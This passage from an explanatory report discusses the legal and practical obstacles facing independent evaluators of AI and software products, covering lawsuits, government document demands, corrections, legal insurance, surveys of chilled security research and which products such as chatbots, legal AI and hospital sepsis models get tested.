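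The judge was still right to refuse the emergency order. Nobody could have settled a technical dispute about software settings in a few days, and a rule that let vendors block disputed tests would also block accurate ones. NSS could have avoided the problem by leaving Falcon unrated and explaining why. Evaluators who lose access halfway through a test should normally do the same, and all evaluators should ask the vendor to confirm the settings before testing.

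### Correcting or withdrawing a result

*Consumer Reports* withdrew a flawed test much faster, about two weeks after publication. In January 2007 it reported that most of the 12 infant car seats it had tested failed in crashes. The side-impact test was meant to simulate a crash at 38 miles per hour, but US safety officials found that the conditions were closer to a crash at more than 70. The magazine asked outside experts to investigate and published an account of what had gone wrong.

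Withdrawal was the right choice because the mistake affected the main conclusion and nobody could recalculate the results for a slower crash. It was also urgent, since parents might have stopped using seats that worked. If an evaluator can recalculate the result, a correction is usually better.

Suppose a vendor shows that 12 of the 66 chatbot answers an evaluator marked wrong were correct. The evaluator should add a correction near the top of the report, such as "On 4 March we reduced the number of wrong answers from 66 to 54 because we had misread the refund rules for sale items." The evaluator should also update the headline, ranking, data file and social media posts, and tell any newspaper that repeated the old number.

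The same misreading may have affected other products, so the evaluator should recheck every product's answers on that rule, including those it marked correct. Rechecking only the complaining vendor's failures would give that vendor an unfair advantage over its rivals. Editing the page without a note is a poor choice, because the vendor can produce an archived copy and ask what else has changed.

Some laws limit a publisher's liability if it offers or prints a prompt correction. In California, a person or company that sues a news publication for libel can recover only provable financial losses, unless they demanded a correction within 20 days of learning of the statement and the publication failed to print one. That rule covers news outlets that publish at least weekly, so it may not protect a research group that publishes an annual report. In England, a publisher can make a formal "offer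 of amends", which includes a correction, an apology and compensation. If the vendor refuses, the offer can serve as a defence unless the publisher knew the statement was false.

A lawyer should check the wording of an apology, but that shouldn't delay the correction itself.

### X Corp. v. Media Matters

In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, published screenshots of large companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Several advertisers suspended their spending, and days later X sued Media Matters in a Texas federal court for business disparagement and interference with its contracts. The case concerns a social network, but testers of AI safeguards use methods similar to those of Media Matters.

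X alleges that Media Matters got the screenshots by hand-picking the accounts in its feed and refreshing until the advertisements appeared beside the posts it wanted. According to the passage quoted in Wccftech's *The “Thermonuclear Lawsuit” Lobbed By Elon Musk’s X Against Media Matters*, this produced 13 to 15 times as many advertisements per hour as an average user would see. Media Matters calls the case frivolous and an attempt to bully critics.

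The finding was worth publishing because an advertiser may care about even one such placement. As with rewritten chatbot prompts, stating the number of attempts would have made the finding harder to challenge.

In August 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor let the case proceed. According to Fortune (2024), he held that a Texas court could hear it partly because Media Matters had targeted companies based there, including AT&T. He did not decide whether the article was misleading. Five months earlier, a judge in California had dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

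Much of the dispute since then has been over documents and where the case should be heard. Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al* reports that in May 2025 O'Connor refused to move the case to California, ruling that Media Matters had waived any contractual right to a transfer. When a lawsuit arrives, an evaluator's lawyer should therefore check immediately for a contract clause on where disputes are to be heard. X also resisted having its owner, Elon Musk, questioned, describing him as "one of the busiest men on the planet".

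On 23 April 2026 the judge ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). The court appears not to have issued a final judgment by early December 2026. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees in disputes with Musk and with government officials.

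### When a government demands the documents

Governments can also pressure evaluators. On the day X sued Media Matters, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation of the group, and later demanded its records. A federal judge blocked the demand in 2024 as likely retaliation for the group's reporting, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2025.

The US Federal Trade Commission sent NewsGuard a similar demand on 20 May 2025. It concerned NewsGuard's reliability ratings of news outlets, which some advertisers use to decide where to advertise, not its audits of chatbots. The demand had 31 parts and went back to January 2018. The commission asked for documents about the ratings and how NewsGuard produced them, the names of NewsGuard's customers, its communications with them and its financial records.

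The Commission said it was investigating whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott certain publishers. Andrew Ferguson, its chairman, had accused NewsGuard in November 2024 of leading such boycotts to censor conservative media. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) cited this accusation and similar remarks as evidence that the Commission was punishing the company for its journalism. By then, complying with the demand had cost NewsGuard the equivalent of more than 28 per cent of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

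The Commission rejected the petition in March 2026. Ferguson wrote in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the demand was one of 17 still outstanding in a broad investigation and that the other recipients had not published the same things as NewsGuard. He treated the expense as a normal part of any investigation and noted that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed its work in response.

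NewsGuard had handed over 41,183 pages and held at least ten meetings with the Commission's staff. Those negotiations led the staff in January 2026 to accept NewsGuard's earlier answers for all but five of the 31 parts and to narrow four of those five.

Ferguson also rejected NewsGuard's claim to a journalist's right to withhold material. Even if such a right existed, he wrote, it would protect only material gathered to inform the public, and NewsGuard appeared to license its ratings to paying customers. NewsGuard had also not listed the documents it wanted to protect. A court might disagree with him about the law, but an evaluator that both publishes and sells ratings should keep its reporting files separate from its customer files and list what it is withholding.

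NewsGuard sued the Commission on 6 February 2026, and in April the Commission withdrew the demand. Its lawyer told the court that a settlement with the advertising companies Dentsu, WPP and Publicis had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard", according to The Washington Times (2026). The Commission presented the settlement as proof that it had not been retaliating. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, replied that his company had no contracts with those three companies.

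The withdrawal left other restrictions in place. The Commission approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on a condition that NewsGuard says effectively bars the merged company from using its ratings. The later settlement contains similar terms. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the condition for now because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, according to NewsGuard's lawyer, quoted in the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeals judges have questioned its lawyer about that harm. They do not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

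No court has decided whether the Commission retaliated against NewsGuard. In August 2025, another judge blocked a similar Commission demand to Media Matters, finding that the Commission would not have issued it without a retaliatory motive. The Commission has appealed. That decision and Ferguson's own remarks make NewsGuard's accusation plausible, although the breadth of the investigation is some evidence against it. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* called the withdrawal a huge win for free speech, but NewsGuard had already paid for 11 months of compliance.

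### Who pays for the defence

An evaluator may be able to get help with legal costs from an insurer, an employer or an organisation that defends free speech. The help available varies by policy and country.

| Source of help | What it may cover | Common gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Media liability insurance | Lawyers, settlements and damages in defamation, privacy and copyright cases | Breach of contract, deliberate wrongdoing and some government demands |
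| General business insurance | Some defamation and disparagement claims | Companies whose main business is publishing |
| Employer | Lawyers and damages for work done as part of the job | Personal posts, unapproved tests and freelance work |
| Legal defence group | Free lawyers or a grant towards fees | Cases outside its mission, and usually any damages |

Media liability policies normally make the evaluator pay the first part of each claim. Many also deduct lawyers' fees from the total amount insured, so a long case can use up the coverage before a court awards any damages. Linkletter's case is a reason for evaluators to ask, before buying a policy, whether it covers contract and confidentiality claims and the cost of answering a subpoena.

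An evaluator usually has to tell its insurer about a threat promptly, and the insurer may refuse to pay if the evaluator settles or admits liability without the insurer's consent. This can complicate a correction. The evaluator can normally correct a factual error and explain how it happened without admitting liability, but it should tell the insurer first.

Employees have better protection if they can show that the test was part of their job. California, for example, requires employers to cover necessary losses directly caused by an employee's duties. A university researcher should therefore get the project approved in writing and ask whether the university would cover claims over posts on a personal account. Freelancers should check their contracts, since some require the writer to reimburse the publisher for losses from a lawsuit.

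Free legal help is valuable, but not everyone can get it. EFF represented Johnson, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression filed NewsGuard's lawsuit. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, which began in 2023, helps pay lawyers for people who face legal action over good-faith security research. An ordinary accuracy test probably wouldn't qualify. These groups also choose cases that may set a useful precedent, so someone with a minor contract dispute may have to pay for a lawyer.

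An evaluator should buy liability insurance before telling the vendor about the findings. Many media liability policies cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force, and they exclude disputes the evaluator knew about when it bought the policy.

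## Which failures reach the public

Court records document lawsuits like Proctorio's and X's, but there is usually no record of the tests people abandon for fear of being sued. A failure can stay hidden because no evaluator can get access to the product, or because someone with access is afraid to test it. Evaluators who do test it may soften the result, remove the vendor's name, or leave a damaging report unpublished.

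LexisNexis withdrew its scores from Vals's report, and Iterate.ai's researchers concealed the name of a hosting company. Readers know this only because the evaluators disclosed it. Estimating how often vendors withdraw scores or researchers conceal names requires asking them directly.

### Asking 75 companies for permission

Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues recruited two professors and two independent security researchers for *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017). The four wrote to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software, asking each for permission to look for security flaws in one of its products.

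Fifteen companies agreed and five refused. Most of the others never answered. The professors got permission from 13 of the 38 companies they approached, and the independent researchers from only 2 of 37. (The paper's own rates, 13 of 33 and 2 of 20, leave out companies that may never have seen the request or that insisted on a phone call.)

Only two of the 15 companies gave permission without conditions. Four wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a non-disclosure agreement.

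Only four people sent the requests, and both professors were well known in their field, so a less prominent academic might have done worse. One of the independent researchers also didn't follow up by post, but the gap was already wide by email, where companies answered 26 of the professors' requests and 6 of the independents'. A company that ignores an email might never sue anyone, so these figures measure willingness to give permission, not the risk of testing without it.

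Three researchers who were initially willing to send requests for the study withdrew, two of them because of the problem it was investigating. These two feared retaliation from companies they dealt with or that funded their projects.

### What security researchers report

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed people who look for security flaws, and 110 of them answered the main questions.

| Experience | Share of respondents |
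|---|---|
| Had feared legal action over their research | 49% |
| Agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a product | 38% |
| Had received a legal threat | 22% |
| Had been sued | 2% |

One respondent said they "had to drop the name of the product", another "sat on a vuln for a decade", and a third passed data anonymously to a journalist. Others published despite the threats.

One respondent avoided products from companies that threaten researchers. If many people do this, the public record will make the most aggressive vendors' products look safer than they are. Suppose two products have ten serious flaws each, and threats scare off half the people who would have tested one of them. That product might have five published flaws to its rival's ten, and so look twice as safe.

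The survey can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers invited 1,369 people, and those who had faced legal trouble had more reason to answer. If none of the people who didn't respond had ever received a threat, the true share would be under 2 per cent instead of 22. The survey could also understate the share, because people who had left the field out of fear were less likely to be on the mailing lists used to find participants.

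People's accounts of their own motives are also unreliable. A quarter of the respondents who said they had never feared legal action still agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a product. The researchers partly addressed this by asking about four other obstacles, such as a lack of computing power, without revealing which one interested them. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly about legal concerns as about the other obstacles on average. This is decent evidence that legal worries matter to a minority of security researchers, and it doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

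### Newer interviews

The survey predates *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's 2022 policy, both of which made prosecution for good-faith research less likely. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (2026), Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades. They also spoke to eight lawyers and other professionals who help researchers in legal trouble.

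In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), researchers named contract law as a risk far more often than any other area of law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act came next, followed by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and defamation. This fits the recent court decisions, which have narrowed computer-crime law but left terms of service largely alone. In *Self-censorship on the rise*, a separate study of British newsrooms, several editors also described a shift away from defamation, in their case towards confidentiality and privacy.

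Pisaniello and colleagues describe researchers who abandoned projects or kept security flaws to themselves. Withholding a flaw can be dangerous as well as unhelpful, because someone may offer to buy it. Three of those interviewed were offered "life-changing money" for their undisclosed flaws and their silence, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a post by disclose.io, which campaigns to protect security researchers.

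Park and Thomas chose people who had experienced legal risk, so their interviews can't show what share of all researchers give up. Researchers may withhold results for reasons other than the law. In earlier interviews reported by Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*, researchers also wanted to avoid harming third parties or damaging their own reputations.

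### The missing survey of AI evaluators

No survey appears to have asked people who test AI products how often they have dropped a test or withheld a result for legal reasons. Two papers describe obstacles to testing but don't give a rate of abandoned tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites reviews of the wider auditing field, which found that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) lists the risks of testing health chatbots through a browser, including blocked accounts and lawyers' letters, and argues that researchers have no reliable way to get permission.

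The security figures are a poor substitute. Security researchers often bypass protections, which gives a vendor more grounds for complaint than testing a product with tax questions does. But a small consumer group may have less legal help than a professional security researcher and may give up sooner. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that researchers' ability to take a legal risk depends on their identity and status.

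Self-reports can show that deterrence happens and how it works, but not what an abandoned test would have found or whether the person would have run it if the law had been clearer. A better study would register planned tests at the start and track which ones evaluators published, changed or dropped. Researchers could also compare the number of published tests before and after a vendor removed a restrictive clause.

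Evaluators' access to unreleased models is changing, so the problem could shift from missing tests to softened results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, but warns that such testing still relies on the goodwill of a few companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a safe harbour into these agreements, so that evaluators have less reason to narrow their tests or tone down their conclusions. This is sensible, but it won't help much if evaluators mainly worry about losing access the following year.

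### Why so little is known about legal AI

Guha and colleagues give mostly commercial and practical reasons for the lack of public tests of legal AI. Legal AI is a useful case because its makers and buyers know the law well, so lawsuits might seem an obvious reason.

| Reason | Kind |
|---|---|
| Lawyers must keep clients' information confidential, so testers lack realistic documents | Legal |
| A few companies control comprehensive access to US case law | Commercial, partly legal |
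| Most vendors sell only to institutions such as law firms | Commercial |
| Vendors prefer flattering tests, and law firms have reason to keep useful results from competitors | Commercial |
| Trained lawyers have to mark most answers by hand | Money |
| Laws differ between places and change over time, so tests need constant renewal | Money |
| State regulators of lawyers lack technical staff, and few buyers can judge a vendor's figures | Expertise |
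| Academics get credit for a new test but little for repeating it on newer products | Academic incentives |

The last reason helps explain why nobody appears to have rerun the Stanford study on the current Westlaw and Lexis products. A repeat would help lawyers, but it would do much less for a researcher's career than the original did.

No-publication clauses and threats of lawsuits are not among the reasons the paper gives. Their absence is only weak evidence that they don't matter, because the paper is an argument about institutions and involved no data collection. Contract terms can also add to the work of research, as when LexisNexis's ban on automated access left the Stanford team working by hand.

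When independent results are scarce, vendors' own figures get more attention than they deserve. Paxton AI, for example, announced more than 94 per cent accuracy on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". Guha and colleagues explain that the test covered only whether one case had explicitly overruled another, a task on which simple word-counting programs score almost perfectly.

### Chatbots

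For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four products the same 30 questions about the news. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers from May and June 2025.

They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The rate was 76 per cent for Gemini, 37 for Copilot, 36 for ChatGPT and 30 for Perplexity. Many of these problems were missing or incorrect sources, which affected 72 per cent of Gemini's answers. Significant inaccuracies affected only 20 per cent of answers overall, so it would be incorrect to report that chatbots get nearly half of news questions wrong.

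The broadcasters judging the answers had a stake in the results. They instructed the chatbots to use their reporting where possible, and they want more control over how AI companies use it. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) also urges regulators to enforce existing laws on information and media. But the broadcasters published their method, and they reported that in the BBC's share of the tests, the rate of significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since its first study. All these figures describe products from mid-2025.

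Some chatbot features may be hard to test even with an account. According to *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), ChatGPT now has a health feature that can draw on a user's medical records. Little is known about how much the consumer chatbot's answers to health questions differ from those of the developer service.

### Hospital software

An outsider can't buy hospital software and try it at home. A meaningful test also needs patient records, so the evaluators are usually the vendor's own customers.

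Epic, the largest supplier of US hospital record systems, released a model in 2018 that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used the model, published a test of it in 2021. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those (67 per cent), according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, yet it still sent alerts for 18 per cent of patients.

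Epic had reported much better results and, as with Westlaw's error rate, the dispute was partly about what to count. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes. He thought this definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

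Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the independent results broadly supported Epic's.

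False alarms remained common with the new version. With the alert level set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It performed better than the old version at every hospital. However, Epic reported that more than 100 health organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan test.

### Hiring and policing tools

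Job applicants see only their own results, so they can't tell whether a hiring tool treats one group worse than another. The employer and the vendor hold that data. In 2021, a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* tried two automated interview tools and read aloud from a German Wikipedia page instead of answering. One still rated her English as competent. That failure is embarrassing, but it doesn't show whether the tool is biased, because measuring bias takes results from many applicants.

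Even with a legal duty to publish, the public may learn little. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission bias audits and post a summary. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the institute Data & Society checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers can largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the other 373 were not necessarily breaking it.

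Police software is also sold to institutions, but outsiders can sometimes get data through public-records laws. The news site The Markup obtained 23,631 crime predictions that the company Geolitica made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey. It wrote in 2023 that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type.

Face recognition is unusual among policing tools because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested it regularly since 1994. Vendors submit their software, and NIST runs it on images the vendors haven't seen. These tests measure how well the software matches faces, but not how carefully police use the matches.

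| Product | Ease of access | Typical contract limits | A published independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots | Easy, often free | Bans on automated questions, few on publishing scores | EBU and BBC: significant problems in 45% of news answers |
| Legal research tools | Difficult without an institution's subscription | Vary, and may ban automated questions | Stanford, 2024: Westlaw hallucinated on 33% of questions, Lexis+ AI on 17% |
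| Hospital software | Very difficult for anyone but a customer | US law bars many gag clauses | Wong and colleagues: the new sepsis model beat the old one but raised many false alarms |
| Hiring tools | Difficult, since applicants see only their own results | Agreed with each employer and rarely public | *MIT Technology Review*, 2021: one tool accepted German as English |
| Policing tools | Difficult, except through public records or NIST | Agreed with each police force and sometimes open to records requests | NIST: regular tests of face recognition |

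### Are the most used products simply tested most?

Evaluators may test chatbots so often because so many people use them, and legal or practical barriers may have little to do with it. Some evidence supports this. The broadcasters chose the free versions because most people probably use those, and GAO picked the four most popular chatbots for its tests on planning attacks.

But hospital software is widely used too. Epic stores more than 325 million patient records and has about 41 per cent of the US inpatient market. For *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) searched for independent tests of Epic's prediction tools from January 2018 to August 2025 and found only 22 studies that met their standards. Three of the five tools with more than one study did worse than Epic had reported.

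The second sepsis model was in use at 731 hospitals by August 2025. In February 2026, more than three years after its release, Wong and colleagues published what they describe as its first independent test at several health systems. Independent tests of a popular chatbot usually appear within three weeks of its release. Five of the 22 studies in the review by Patel and colleagues used patients from the University of Michigan, which suggests that tests happen where researchers have the data and expertise.

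Vals's 2025 legal research test similarly did not include the leading products, Westlaw and Lexis. NewsGuard, by contrast, regularly tested Pi, a chatbot with far fewer users than ChatGPT, because anyone could open an account.

Popularity seems to influence which chatbots get tested, but access has more influence on which kinds of product get tested. This comparison rests on a handful of cases, and other differences also matter. A journalist can check an answer about the news, but checking a sepsis warning requires medical records and a clinical definition of sepsis. More newspaper readers use ChatGPT than buy hospital software.

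Gag clauses can't explain much of the gap between chatbots and hospital software, since US law restricts them for certified record systems, yet the tests are still rare. They may matter more after someone has gained access, found a fault and must decide whether to publish it and whether to name the vendor.

Location also affects which failures reach the public. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites research showing that people from the Global South are underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society. Even the broadcasters' study, which covered 14 languages, had no participants from Africa or Latin America. There may be no legal obstacle to testing whether a chatbot gives bad answers in Yoruba or Quechua, but someone still has to pay for the test and find people who can mark the answers.
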